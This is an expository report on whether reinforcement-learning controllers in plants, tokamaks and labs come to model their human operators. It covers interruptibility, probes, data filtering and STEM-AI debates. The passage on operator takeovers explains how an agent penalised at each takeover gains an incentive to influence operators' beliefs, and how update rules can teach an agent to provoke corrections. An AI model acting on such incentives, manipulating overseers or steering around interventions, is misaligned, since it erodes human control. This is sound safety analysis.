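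Designers can get the right behaviour in both grid worlds by choosing which action to record. If the data contain the move the drunken agent intended rather than the random one it made, Q-learning treats the randomness as part of the environment and learns to avoid the whisky. This works only if the interference depends on what the agent would do in its current state, and not on the rest of its policy.

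### A building system that changes commands

The same choice arises in a cooling plant. In Luo and colleagues' study, the building management system ran its own safety checks and could alter the agent's commands before they reached the equipment. Suppose the agent requests water at 50 °F and the building system lowers this to 47 °F. If the training data record 47, the agent learns the effect of 47-degree water but nothing about the building system. It may keep requesting 50 because it has no data on what happens when it does. The proofs about Q-learning don't apply here, since a fixed limit never lets the agent try 50. If the training data record 50, the agent learns that requesting 50 has the same effect as requesting 47, and so in effect learns the limit.

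Luo and colleagues define the building system as part of the plant's response to an action, which corresponds to recording the action the agent requested. Their agent also learned from the power the plant actually used over the next 15 minutes, including any effect of altered commands. In this respect it is closer to Empirical Sarsa than to Q-learning, and it could learn to allow for the building system's corrections. Programmed checks made these corrections, so the agent learned at most indirectly from the engineers who wrote the checks.

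It had much less opportunity to learn about takeovers, because its final training data came only from periods when the agent was in control. Leaving out the periods when operators were in control can also mislead an agent, as Orseau and Armstrong warn. If operators stepped in whenever a certain setting began to overheat the building, the data would omit the setting's worst results, and the agent would overrate that setting.

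In control engineering, a safety filter is a program that corrects unsafe actions. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, analyse filters that replace a forbidden action with the nearest permitted one. Many forbidden actions then produce the same result and reward, so the agent can't tell which of them was nearly right. A common remedy is to subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with the size of the correction. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) points out a similar problem with complete takeovers. What happens next no longer depends on the agent's policy, so the agent gets little evidence about how to avoid another takeover.

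Agents can nevertheless adapt to a filter without explicitly modelling it. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, trained four-legged robots to play a touchdown game with a filter built into the environment. In simulation, the resulting policies beat those from eight other safe-learning methods. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that a policy trained this way may rely on the filter. That would matter in a plant if engineers removed the filter after training.

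### Overrides that look like noise

When a person rather than a program overrides the agent, how much the agent can gain by modelling her depends on what drives her decisions. Sometimes they have nothing to do with the agent. An operator might switch it off about once a week because of a network fault or a visit from the fire inspector. If the agent's actions affect neither the chance of a takeover nor what follows, takeovers affect its planning only by making later rewards slightly less certain. With five-minute steps, one takeover a week is equivalent to lowering a discount factor of 0.99 to about 0.9895. At most, this rewards the agent for learning a human trace that is of almost no use to it.

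### Overrides that follow a pattern

An operator may also take over at set times, as in Luo and colleagues' test, which alternated daily between the agent and the old rules. An agent can predict such handovers with only a clock, so here too it is rewarded only for learning a human trace. Orseau and Armstrong give the example of a robot that somebody interrupts at 2 a.m. every night. They say the robot should not ignore the interruption but should finish or secure its work beforehand, which they think may require a completely different solution.

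A model of the operator's behaviour becomes useful if the operator responds to conditions that the agent affects. Suppose that warmer water saves 2 kWh in a five-minute step but carries a 1 per cent risk that the operator takes over for 12 hours and returns to the old rules. Those rules use 5 kWh more per step than the agent's cautious setting, or 720 kWh over the 12 hours. The expected loss is 7.2 kWh, so an agent that plans a day ahead and accounts for takeovers should keep the water cool. An agent that counts only the next 15 minutes calculates an expected loss of 0.15 kWh and takes the risk. A Q-learning agent also takes the risk, however far ahead it plans, if the data record the operator's settings as actions.

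As with the office staff and their coolers, the agent needs to predict what the operator will do but not why. Recent evidence about how people intervene comes mainly from robots. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) had eight people supervise a simulated robot arm on three tasks. In about 200,000 recorded steps, a lack of progress over the preceding steps distinguished the moments when people took over, while the quality of the current action, which researchers had often assumed was the trigger, hardly did. An agent would therefore need some record of the recent past to predict a takeover. It would not need to represent the supervisor's thoughts, since a rule based only on recent progress ranked six learning algorithms in the same order as tests with real people.

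Many robot developers want their agents to learn from takeovers. According to the survey in *UniIntervene++* (2026), one method treats the start of a takeover as a negative reward, and another treats takeovers both as corrections and as evidence of how much people trust the robot. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) trains a network as a behavioural model that learns the criterion people use to decide when to intervene, so that the robot can ask for help at the right moments.

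Teegavarapu and colleagues give the robot a bonus for each corrected step, rather than penalising takeovers, to steer it towards what people showed it. With an ordinary critic, the bonus spreads back to the steps before the correction and rewards the mistakes that made a person step in. The researchers therefore train two critics. One learns from the task's reward alone and supplies all the estimates of future reward, while the other adds the bonus only at the corrected step. Without this separation, the robot succeeded less often as they increased the bonus. So the details of an update rule can determine whether an agent learns to provoke corrections, even if nobody wants it to.

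Operators also take over less often as an agent improves. *Harnessing human expertise for high-precision robotic assembly in industrialized construction* (2026) describes this for a robot that installers supervise. The agent therefore gets most of its evidence about people while it is still clumsy. If they later trust it more or watch it less closely, its predictions of their behaviour may be out of date.

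### Overrides that depend on what the operator thinks

Two operators may see the same temperatures and respond differently because one of them believes a sensor is broken. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, built this kind of dependence into a robot's training. In their model, a person has to decide whether to step in before seeing the robot's next action, so the decision depends on what she expects the robot to do. She is likely to intervene if it is moving quickly towards a glass jar at the edge of a worktop, and less likely if the jar is plastic. If her own action would be $a$, the probability that she intervenes is

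$$\Phi\bigl(Q(s,a)-\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\hat\pi}[Q(s,a')]-c\bigr),$$

where $\hat\pi$ is her idea of the robot's policy, $c$ is the effort of intervening and $\Phi$ is the same bell-curve area as in the formula for expected improvement. If her action is worth 5, the effort is 1 and she expects the robot's action to be worth 3, she intervenes with probability 84 per cent. If she expects it to be worth 4.5, the probability is 31 per cent, even if the robot is about to do exactly the same thing.

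Korkmaz and Bıyık train one network to represent $\hat\pi$ and another to serve as the robot's policy. The first is a psychological model that helps the robot learn from the times when nobody intervened, which suggest that the person was satisfied. They discard this network after training and keep the policy, which has learned to choose the actions the person would choose and so may still contain a behavioural model.

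A plant agent would benefit from a psychological model of its operator only if it received evidence of the operator's beliefs, those beliefs affected its reward, and its learning rule took account of takeovers. The campus chiller agent's inputs contain almost no information about whether an operator distrusts a sensor, so differences of opinion between operators would look like noise to it. An agent that exchanges messages with staff, as GPT-5 did when its proposals led them to buy reagents, could receive much better evidence. If it also lost reward at every takeover, it would have an incentive to influence operators' beliefs as well as predict them. A learning rule that ignores takeovers removes this incentive, but the agent then won't prepare the plant for a handover either, so engineers have to program that themselves.

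## How to test whether a trained agent models people

An agent may never learn to model its operator, even when doing so would be useful, and it may pick up information about people that it has no use for. To find out what it has learned, engineers have to check whether its inputs carry information about people, then separately check whether its network represents and uses that information.

### Data that other builders could have produced

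David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher, proposed a strict standard for training data. He argued that an AI can't learn particular facts about subjects such as human psychology if its training data would have been equally likely had different minds in a different universe built the AI. He imagines octopus minds made of organosilicon (compounds of carbon and silicon), in a universe whose atoms follow the Bohr model, with electrons circling the nucleus in fixed orbits. The board game Go meets this standard if the AI learns it only by playing against itself. Dalrymple suggests that a simulator in which randomly shaped objects move under Newton's laws would be more useful for engineering, though perhaps riskier.

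Bayes' rule shows why the standard works. Let $D$ be the training data, $H$ the hypothesis that humans built the AI and $O$ the hypothesis that the octopuses did. Then

$$\frac{P(H\mid D)}{P(O\mid D)}=\frac{P(D\mid H)}{P(D\mid O)}\cdot\frac{P(H)}{P(O)}.$$

If the data are equally likely either way, the middle fraction is 1, and even a perfect reasoner keeps its starting odds. Passing the test therefore shows a limit on what any learner could infer from the data, however capable. Failing it proves much less, because a network may never extract the evidence in the data.

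Dalrymple also requires that the computation have no clock, network connection or source of randomness, so that its result depends only on the data. Critics replied that rounding errors reveal something about the processor and that cosmic rays can flip bits in memory. He agreed that engineers can't close these channels perfectly but thought them negligible. At the fault rates he cites, a training run as long as that of GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, would have at most 0.06 memory faults. A controller that reads live sensors gets far more information about the outside world from its inputs than through these channels.

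The strict standard excludes anything that depends on real atoms, which covers nearly everything in the four settings. Water would evaporate differently under other atomic laws, and powders would react differently. Even the TCV simulator fails the standard, because although its force balance is classical physics, it draws resistivity from a range that researchers took from real plasmas. Dalrymple was this strict because he also wanted to be able to keep virology and biochemistry out of an AI. Someone who worries only about models of people can use a weaker standard that keeps Earth and its physics and changes only the builders.

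| Setting | Passes the weaker standard | Fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Tokamaks | Simulated plasma physics, targets drawn at random | The layout of a particular machine, archives of past pulses |
| Chip floorplanning | The geometry of blocks and wires, randomly generated circuits | Real netlists, clusters based on a commercial tool's initial placement |
| Cooling and process plants | How water, air and machines exchange heat, the weather | The weekly load, comfort limits, records of old control rules |
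| Self-driving laboratories | Results of experiments drawn at random | Published recipes, targets that chemists chose, a language model's suggestions |

The entries in the last column differ greatly in how much they reveal about people. The position of a coil reveals almost nothing about how its builders think, whereas a language model's suggestions draw on a detailed picture of human thinking. Designers could replace some of these items with random ones, but an agent would then practise on things like random circuits, which nobody wants. Byrnes doubts that more than a few very narrow areas of engineering would meet the strict standard.

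A more basic objection is that designers can only remove the human patterns they notice, and people easily mistake their own habits for facts about the world. An engineer who deletes the calendar from a cooling plant's data may overlook that the airflow still changes every other Tuesday, when a technician replaces the air filters. Critics of AI without human models conclude that anyone who believes an AI has no such models is probably mistaken, and that it's safer to design for some human influence getting through. This is a strong argument against certifying data by inspection. It is weaker if a program generates all the data, because every human choice is then somewhere in the program, but somebody still has to recognise those choices as human.

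### Whether filtering keeps knowledge out

The most relevant evidence on whether removing the offending data keeps a network ignorant comes from language models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text without material related to biological weapons. Their filter first flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list. The strictest version discarded every flagged document, about 8 per cent of the main training set. A milder version used a classifier in the last stage of training to let harmless documents back in.

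When they couldn't compare the possible answers side by side, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their performance on unrelated subjects did not suffer. They also resisted later attempts to teach them the missing biology, through 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of text. Methods that suppress knowledge in a finished model failed more than ten times sooner.

But the filtered models could still use the biology if the prompt included a passage with the answer. No defence that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood retraining combined with such passages. Other researchers had filtered out toxic text, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of the documents, but not for general tendencies, which a model can show without it.

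If they are right, filtering won't remove a language model's picture of people, because nearly all human writing contributes to it. Filtering plant data looks more promising, since much of the information about people is in a few places, such as the weekly load and the operators' commands. However, a working plant keeps supplying that information, so engineers would have to keep filtering for as long as the agent ran. A cooling agent with a memory might train on a load with no weekly cycle and then observe the real cycle in its first month of work, just as the filtered language models were given the missing biology in a prompt. If the agent also retrained every day, as the campus agent did, the cycle would soon affect its weights too.

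### Probes and interventions

Between its input and its output, a network computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a simple formula that predicts some fact from them:

$$\hat y=w\cdot a+b.$$

Here $a$ is the list of activations, and researchers fit the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ on examples where they know the answer. They keep the formula simple so that it can't compute the fact by itself. They also compare the result with that of a probe on the raw inputs or on an untrained network, because either may contain enough information for a fairly good guess.

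A successful probe shows that the information is present in the network's activations. To find out whether the network uses it, researchers intervene by changing the activations and watching what the network does. The simplest way is to replace the activation vector $a$ with $a+\alpha v$, where $v$ is a direction that represents the information, often taken from the probe, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change.

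*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) distinguishes three possible findings. A fact is weakly decodable if a probe can predict it on data like those used to fit the probe. It is strongly decodable if the same probe still works after researchers change the circumstances that determine the fact. It is steerable if shifting the activations along the probe's direction changes the network's decisions.

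The last step can show that a model does not use what a probe detects. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes a test in which researchers deleted features from a model's activations. Deleting features that mattered to both the probe and the model changed the model's output much more often than deleting the same number of features that mattered only to the probe. Deleting the probe-only features changed the probe's reading but not the model's behaviour.

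### A chess network that estimates its players' skill

Two studies of chess networks show what probes can reveal about how a network represents people, and how easily one could misread the results. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained small language models on the moves of 16 million games that people had played online. The models learned to predict the next character using only text such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". The text didn't state the rules or identify the players.

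Probes on the larger model's activations identified what was on each square of the board with 99.6 per cent accuracy. Another probe classified White as a weak player (rated below 1550) or a strong one (rated above 2050) with 90.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 69.3 per cent for a probe on an untrained network.

Karvonen then intervened. He averaged the model's activations over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak ones, which gave him a direction for skill. He had the model play 5,000 games against a chess program at its lowest level with each setting:

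| Start of the game | No change | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 69.6% won | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% won | 43.2% | 5.9% |

The model was therefore using its estimate of skill to choose moves. After 20 random moves, it apparently predicted the bad play that usually follows such an opening. The probe classified 99.4 per cent of these games as played by weak players, although no player had chosen the moves. The estimate may therefore reflect the quality of the play so far more than a fact about a person. This estimate still helps the model predict what people will do next, so it counts as a narrow behavioural model.

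The games are artifacts, and the model extracted information about their makers from them because its training rewarded doing so. A strong player and a weak one make different moves in the same position, so a model predicts moves better if it can tell which is playing. Training a network to continue engineers' floorplans would similarly reward it for telling careful engineers from careless ones, but AlphaChip's training doesn't.

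### Human concepts in a network that never saw a human game

AlphaZero, a DeepMind system, learned chess entirely by playing against itself. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues looked for human chess concepts in its network. They took some concepts from the formula that Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, uses to evaluate positions, and wrote another 116 themselves, including whether a player has two bishops and whether the opponent threatens checkmate. They computed each concept for positions from an archive of human games, fitted probes on up to 100,000 of these positions and tested the probes on others. For comparison, they also fitted probes to the raw board and to random numbers.

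The measure of accuracy was $r^2$, which is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for always guessing the average. The probe for Stockfish's overall score was very inaccurate early in training, but after 64,000 of the million training steps, its $r^2$ exceeded 0.75 from the tenth of the network's 20 blocks onwards. Many other concepts began to emerge around step 32,000, and a second training run gave similar results.

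AlphaZero can't have learned these concepts from people. It presumably arrived at them because they help any player win at chess, human or not. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) reports that AlphaZero's games contain features that human games lack, so it did more than rediscover human chess. McGrath and colleagues warn that their probes measure correlation and may have detected something that tends to accompany a concept rather than the concept itself.

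Finding a human concept in a network with a probe is not evidence that the network models people. To detect such a model, researchers have to probe for something that could have been different while the rules of the game, or the physics, stayed the same. Examples are a chess player's rating and, in a cooling plant, an occupant's patience. A threat to the queen and the heat capacity of water don't meet this condition.

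### What reinforcement-learning agents turn out to represent

Controllers usually learn from reward rather than by predicting text, and researchers have begun to probe agents trained this way too. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The agent had no built-in planning procedure, but probes could predict from its activations which way it would later push a box off each square. Bush and colleagues then used the probes' directions to make the agent push a box along a needlessly long route. In the last layer this worked 81 per cent of the time, against 4 per cent with random directions. Steering the agent's own path in the same way worked 99 per cent of the time, against 28 per cent with random directions.

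The closest test of a behavioural model comes from *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues, 2025). Agents learned to make soup in a simulated kitchen with partners, some quick at preparing ingredients and others at serving. Each agent had a memory, earned reward only for soup and could tell its partner which job to do. Probes could recover the partner's speeds from the agent's memory, and they became more accurate as the agent gained experience with the partner.

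Mon-Williams and colleagues also trained agents that couldn't assign the jobs. Probes did much worse on these agents, even worse than on an agent trained with only one partner. This fits the earlier account of the value of information. The evidence has gaps, because the partners were programs and the researchers did not test whether changing the agent's memory changes its choices. The most interesting result for plants may be that agents that could not see their partner at all still did well with unfamiliar ones, delivering 9.4 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for an agent trained with a single partner. An agent may therefore adapt to people who are outside its sensors' view.

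A probe can also find nothing because the agent never learned a representation that would have helped it. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, gave agents tasks that required them to track a hidden state by remembering a sequence of symbols. The agents had particular trouble when no symbol merged two states into one. In 86 of 103 such tasks, the probe for the state failed, although networks of that design can hold the state. Most of these agents also earned little reward.

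For an agent without a calendar, the day of the week is a hidden state of this kind, because no two days are followed by the same day. A cooling agent might therefore fail to learn the weekly cycle even if knowing it would save energy. It would have an advantage over most of Allchin's agents, though, because it would get a new hint about the day from the load every morning. In one of Allchin's harder tasks, agents learned much more about the hidden state when observations revealed it just one time in ten.

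Allchin scores a probe by how much it improves on always guessing the commonest answer:

$$\text{recovery}=\frac{\text{accuracy}-\text{majority}}{1-\text{majority}}.$$

In the invented office with 251 working days a year, always guessing "working day" is right 69 per cent of the time. A probe with 95 per cent accuracy closes 84 per cent of the gap between that baseline and perfect accuracy, so its recovery is 84 per cent. A probe with 70 per cent accuracy has a recovery of only about 4 per cent.

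### An experiment for a cooling controller

Researchers could combine these methods in a test on a simulated office, where they know what the staff do and believe at every moment. The agent would receive temperatures, flow rates and electricity use, but no clock or calendar. It would need a memory and a reason to look ahead. A discount factor of 0.9999 could provide that reason, since with five-minute steps a reward one week away keeps 82 per cent of its value.

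To look for a human trace, the researchers would probe the agent's memory each evening for whether the next day is a working day. They would train a second agent on the same days in random order, which keeps each day's physics intact but removes the weekly pattern. The trace is present if the probe works on the first agent and fails on the second. To test whether the first agent uses the trace, they would shift its memory towards "working day" on a Saturday evening and see whether it prepares a second chiller for Sunday. A third agent could train in an empty building where machines give off heat in exactly the same weekly pattern. It should give the same results as the first, since a trace doesn't represent anyone.

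Testing for a behavioural model requires simulated people who differ from one another and react to what the agent does. In each simulated office, staff would bring out portable coolers after a set number of warm days in a row, from one to four, and the agent would have to learn the number from experience. The researchers would then probe the agent's internal representations for that number. A comparison agent would see coolers appear just as often, but at times copied from another agent's run, so that its actions could not affect them. If the first agent has a behavioural model and uses it, shifting its representation from "four days" towards "two days" should make it stop leaving the rooms warm for a second day. The same representation would also work for an automatic cooler with a timer, so it counts as a model of human behaviour only because the agent uses it to predict people.

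The test for a psychological model has to separate what staff believe from what is true. It could use the earlier example of staff who are more patient when they think a machine has broken down. In some training runs a machine breaks and nobody tells the staff, and in others they hear a false alarm. An agent that tracks only the machine will wrongly predict patience in the first case and impatience in the second.

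The agent could still pass by learning a separate rule for every sign of a breakdown. To rule this out, researchers should use a belief that affects two kinds of behaviour, such as using coolers and opening windows. During training, a repair van would appear in the car park only at offices where nobody has a cooler, so the agent could learn only how the van affects people's use of windows. The researchers would then show it the van at an office with coolers. If it correctly predicts that people there will wait before using them, it has probably represented the belief once and used it for both predictions.

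| Grade | What the probe looks for | What a push should change |
|---|---|---|
| Human trace | Whether tomorrow is a working day | How many chillers the agent prepares |
| Behavioural model | How many warm days these staff tolerate | When the agent stops leaving the rooms warm |
| Psychological model | Whether staff believe a machine is broken, including when they are wrong | How long the agent leaves the rooms warm, but not how it treats the machine |

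Researchers should compare each intervention with no change, a random change and a change aimed at the wrong target, as *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) recommends. They should also train a copy of the network directly to report each fact. If the copy can't do it, a failed probe on the agent shows only that the network is too small or badly designed. They should probe every layer, because McGrath and colleagues found that some concepts were easy to read in early layers and much harder to read in later ones.

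An agent that gets a positive result in the belief test may still fail to track the mixture of half-beliefs a real person holds, because a simulated employee's belief is only a single variable in a program. A negative result covers only the facts that researchers thought to probe for. As well as using probes, researchers could study the agent's choices, as in the bets behind the world-model theorems.

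Researchers in the four settings have already run parts of such an experiment for other purposes. For example, Cheng and colleagues scrambled the coordinates behind AlphaChip's clusters, and Luo and colleagues tested their networks one action at a time. These tests do not show whether any of the networks represents people.

Before searching the campus chiller agent's networks for the day of the week, engineers could run a much simpler test by training their best classifier to distinguish Sundays from Mondays using only the agent's 50 inputs at a given moment. The networks have no memory, so any information they have about the current day must be in those inputs. If the classifier can't distinguish the days, the agent can't be expected to either, and there is no need to search its networks.

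## How much an agent could learn in these settings

Kumar and Garrabrant were worried about AI that can do most intellectual work. A controller that can only run chillers does not pose that danger, whether or not it models people. These four settings therefore matter to their argument only if an agent could learn general skills there. That depends on how varied its experience is and whether skills learned in one place work in another.

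### Samples, pulses and placements

A cooling plant produces data slowly. Luo and colleagues recorded one sample every five minutes, or about 300 a day, but the facility managers expected the agent to match the old rules within a few weeks. Collecting data for longer only partly helps, because the plant changes. Dirt and mineral deposits reduce a chiller's capacity over months or years, and its efficiency jumps when somebody cleans it, so older records no longer match how the machine behaves.

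Tokamaks produce data much faster, but only in short bursts. Typical pulses last about 10 seconds on EAST and less than one second on J-TEXT, another Chinese tokamak (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026, *Experiment-free disruption prediction for new devices enabled by synthetic diagnostic data augmentation*).

| Setting | Experience it supplies | What limits the supply |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling plant | About 300 samples a day | The plant runs in real time |
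| Tokamak | 0.7 to 10 seconds per pulse on these two machines | The number of pulses physicists run |
| Automated laboratory | 36,000 mixtures in six months at Ginkgo, or about 200 a day | Robots, reagents and staff |
| Chip floorplanning | As many simulated placements as anyone wants | Computing time |

These counts are hard to compare. A two-second pulse on TCV contains 20,000 control steps, which a cooling plant would need more than two months to match, but each step is almost the same as the one before. The mixtures at Ginkgo varied more, though all of them were for making one protein. Chip placements are plentiful, but they all solve the same kind of problem.

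Language models learn from far more data. Ricursive Intelligence, for example, trained its general-purpose model on 12 trillion tokens. Luo and colleagues' networks received 62 numbers per sample, and at that rate a plant would need nearly two million years to supply 12 trillion numbers. A thermometer reading isn't equivalent to a fragment of text, but if anything the comparison understates the gap, because the text covers thousands of subjects while the readings all come from one building's pipes.

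### What a simulator adds

Simulators remove the limit on how many samples an agent can learn from. In Kaushik, Tan and Yu's *Toward Self-Adaptive Physical AI* (2026), a reinforcement-learning agent practised growing wheat for about a million simulated steps in 2 hours and 44 minutes on a single computer. A cooling plant would take nine years to produce as many samples.

Simulators can also give agents a variety of buildings to learn from. *The Smart Buildings Challenge* (Goldfeder, Rai and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which a program generates office buildings at random, varying the number of floors, shape, rooms, wall materials and occupancy. Entrants can practise on as many buildings as they like.

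Much of the knowledge people put into a simulator is about walls, pipes or magnetic fields, and an agent can't learn anything about people from it. But a simulated office also needs occupants. In Goldfeder and colleagues' competition, the controller's inputs include the occupancy, the comfort schedule, the time of day and the day of the week. Comfort has a weight of 0.6 in the reward, while energy costs and carbon emissions have 0.2 each, and a room counts for more when more people are in it. The agent therefore has a reason to learn when people use the building. Kumar and Garrabrant expected an AI trained in a procedurally generated world to be much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video. That still seems right, because office hours reveal much less about people than text does, but designers can still build information about people into a generated world.

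Designers can also keep the timetable out of the part that learns. Raisch, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *Very Exciting*, trained networks to predict how the temperature in a house responds to heating and weather. A separate planner uses these predictions to choose the heating. Only the planner's temperature limits follow the working week. They are 17 to 24 °C during the day from Monday to Friday, and 20 to 21 °C in the evenings, at night and at weekends.

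Networks trained on records of ordinary heating controllers did not control new houses well, because those controllers keep the temperature close to its setpoint and the networks never learn what happens at other temperatures. Luo and colleagues had the same problem with records made under the old control rules. Raisch and colleagues therefore used simulated houses to vary the heating over a much wider range, which would annoy the residents of a real house.

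### From one building or machine to another

Most controllers work well only in the building they were made for. Goldfeder and colleagues blame this partly on differences in equipment and weather, and partly on the scarcity of data from more than one building. Luo and colleagues used the same algorithm at both their sites but had to train the networks on each site's own data. Having to learn each site separately may not be a serious handicap. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that deep reinforcement learning can find good building-control policies with no pre-training and no earlier data. It also warns that most real settings are probably too complex to start that way safely.

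Raisch and colleagues provide the best evidence that a learned skill can transfer between buildings. They trained an agent on 64 simulated houses and tested it, without further training, on 32 others with different insulation, sizes and climates. On a score that combines comfort, heating and abrupt changes in heating, the agent did 6.4 per cent better than a planner with a simpler model that learned in each house, and 36.9 per cent better than a conventional feedback controller. All the houses were single-family homes of a Central European type, each simulated as one zone.

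Tokamak policies carry over between pulses more easily than between machines. In *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (2026), a policy trained on a reconstruction of one pulse kept the plasma on course in simulations of three others without adjustment. On one of these pulses, a conventional controller accumulated less error than one version of the learned policy. Choi and colleagues found that their policy could reach targets outside its training range, but only at some operating points.

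Moving to another machine is harder. Liu and colleagues trained a network on EAST to warn of disruptions, then applied it to 1,596 pulses on J-TEXT without using any J-TEXT experiments in training. It gave accurate early warnings in 50 per cent of cases. They then simulated J-TEXT plasmas, calculated what the machine's X-ray detectors and magnetic coils would have measured, and added the results to the training data, which raised the figure to 57 per cent. This is progress for a machine that supplied no experimental data for training, but ITER must keep disruptions below 1 per cent of pulses at full power, so its warning system will have to do far better.

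How well a policy transfers depends heavily on how varied its training was. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* notes that control becomes less precise when plasma or hardware conditions fall outside the range the agent met in training. The training method also suits other tokamaks, but someone first has to configure a simulator for each one.

Kaushik and colleagues' wheat policy is an extreme case, trained on a single location, soil and year of weather. It yielded 5,976 kilograms per hectare under those conditions, but only 110 with a different location, soil and year. A team of agents based on GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI language model, had no training on the task and yielded 4,152 kilograms per hectare in the first setting and 6,519 in the second. The policy's collapse is better evidence about training on one farm than about reinforcement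 learning in general, and a fairer comparison would have trained the policy on many farms. Still, the language model needed no such training, because it had learned something about farming from text.

Training on Google's chip blocks also helped AlphaChip with new ones. But all this transfer is between similar tasks, such as from one house to another or one circuit to another, so it gives little reason to expect that an agent trained on a thousand cooling plants would be good at chemistry.

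### Would such an agent be useful?

Kumar and Garrabrant raised this problem themselves. A system that models people can use their preferences to work out what would be useful, but without such a model, somebody has to turn each useful task into a precise problem that doesn't refer to people. They thought that even if an AI could prove any theorem or build objects atom by atom, it wouldn't be obvious how to get from there to a good future.

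Specifying the task precisely is itself difficult, because formal objectives usually leave out things that people care about. This is one reason researchers want machines that work out what their users mean, but nobody has a good way to automate that without modelling the users. The alternative is to negotiate a long list of constraints, such as the 83 that Luo and colleagues used. That may be acceptable for a cooling plant, but a city's transit system would need a far longer list, and its designers would be less likely to notice what was missing.

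Kumar and Garrabrant also conceded that human modelling might improve performance. Developers may want to copy certain human abilities, and a system that copies them could also learn a lot about human preferences that is hard to separate out.

Hubinger's assessment of STEM AI was similar. He was unsure whether developers could train such a system at a competitive cost, since it was unclear how hard scientific problems are for machine learning compared with language. He worried more about its usefulness, because restricting an AI to science and engineering could severely limit what it can do. He did not consider this fatal, as advances in protein folding or nanotechnology might be worth more than anything another kind of advanced AI could offer.

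Hubinger thought a less obvious safety problem was that an AI that doesn't think about people can't help align other AI systems with them. It might therefore speed up the development of technology, including more dangerous AI, without making that AI any safer. He suggested directing it towards work that might help indirectly, such as emulating a human brain on a computer, but was unsure whether that would work.

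In the 2021 conversation, Garrabrant defended a modest version of the idea. He thought it plausible that AI could do advanced science without modelling people, that this would be safer, and that it might be enough to "save the world". The idea needs all three to be true, and he thought that likely enough for it to deserve much more attention than it was getting. He also acknowledged a safety drawback, which is that an AI that people don't teach to reason has to discover how by something like evolution, and people may find the result harder to understand.

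Shah was more pessimistic about each of the three claims. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, showed that AI can do some science this way, but he would have bet against it for scientific reasoning in general, because it is much easier for AI to learn reasoning from people. AlphaProof's history fits his view, since its developers started it on human proofs even though it works in formal mathematics. Shah also thought that a plan based on human oversight was many times more likely to succeed. He and Garrabrant agreed that STEM AI would probably not work out, and disagreed mainly about whether the alternatives were good enough to make it unnecessary. Shah still saw value in steering AI towards physics and engineering rather than sales and marketing.

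Byrnes objected to a proposal to train AI in a sealed environment that meets Dalrymple's standard, supposedly with no loss of performance. To make faster processors, he argued, an AI would need detailed knowledge of existing factories, of the tools on the market and of compilers, the programs that translate code for a processor, with samples of real code. It would also need a description in English of what counts as a working processor, and preferably a conversation about the trade-offs. A fully general AI should also be able to design the new factory, buy the land, negotiate with suppliers and apply for permits. Very little of this would be the same in a universe with different physics and different builders, so Byrnes thought the standard left "a few extremely narrow slices at best".

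The proposer replied that this might be a serious concern, but that it was still worth testing how much a sealed system can do. Both points fit the chip industry, where AlphaChip does one part of the work and its creators' new company relies on a language model. Measuring the loss is more useful than arguing about it, as long as the measurements, which so far mostly cover parts of jobs, also cover whole jobs.

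### Specialised controllers and general models

The strongest general models of 2026 learned from human text, and so also learned a psychological model of people. Engineers are now connecting these models to physical equipment, as OpenAI and Ginkgo did with GPT-5.

The use of language models to run buildings is still at an early stage. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 studies of language models in heating, ventilation and air conditioning. Four had reached the pilot stage, and none reported sustained use in a working building. The reviewers classed three as nearly ready and the other 63 as research only. They recommend language models for reading manuals, cleaning up sensor names and supporting operators, and note that conventional machine learning, predictive control and reinforcement learning remain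 more common for fast control. The studies appeared between 2023 and March 2026, so newer models may do better.

In *Evaluating Rollout-Verified Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of a Reasoning Model*, Shioda, Terashima and Nagai (2026) compared the two kinds of controller directly. Each controller ran a simulated four-zone building for five summer days, setting the fan, the cooling valve and five air dampers every five minutes. The baseline was a set of standard engineering rules.

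| Controller | Electricity compared with the rules | Air quality compared with the rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, with no training on the building | 6.8 to 7.4% less | Met the carbon dioxide limit less often |
| Reinforcement learning, trained in the simulator | 4.5% less | Met the limit more often |

GPT-5 brought in less outdoor air, which has to be cooled in summer, so part of its saving probably came from reducing ventilation. The specialised controller handled both energy use and ventilation as the building's owner would want. GPT-5's result is still impressive for a model that had never practised on the building.

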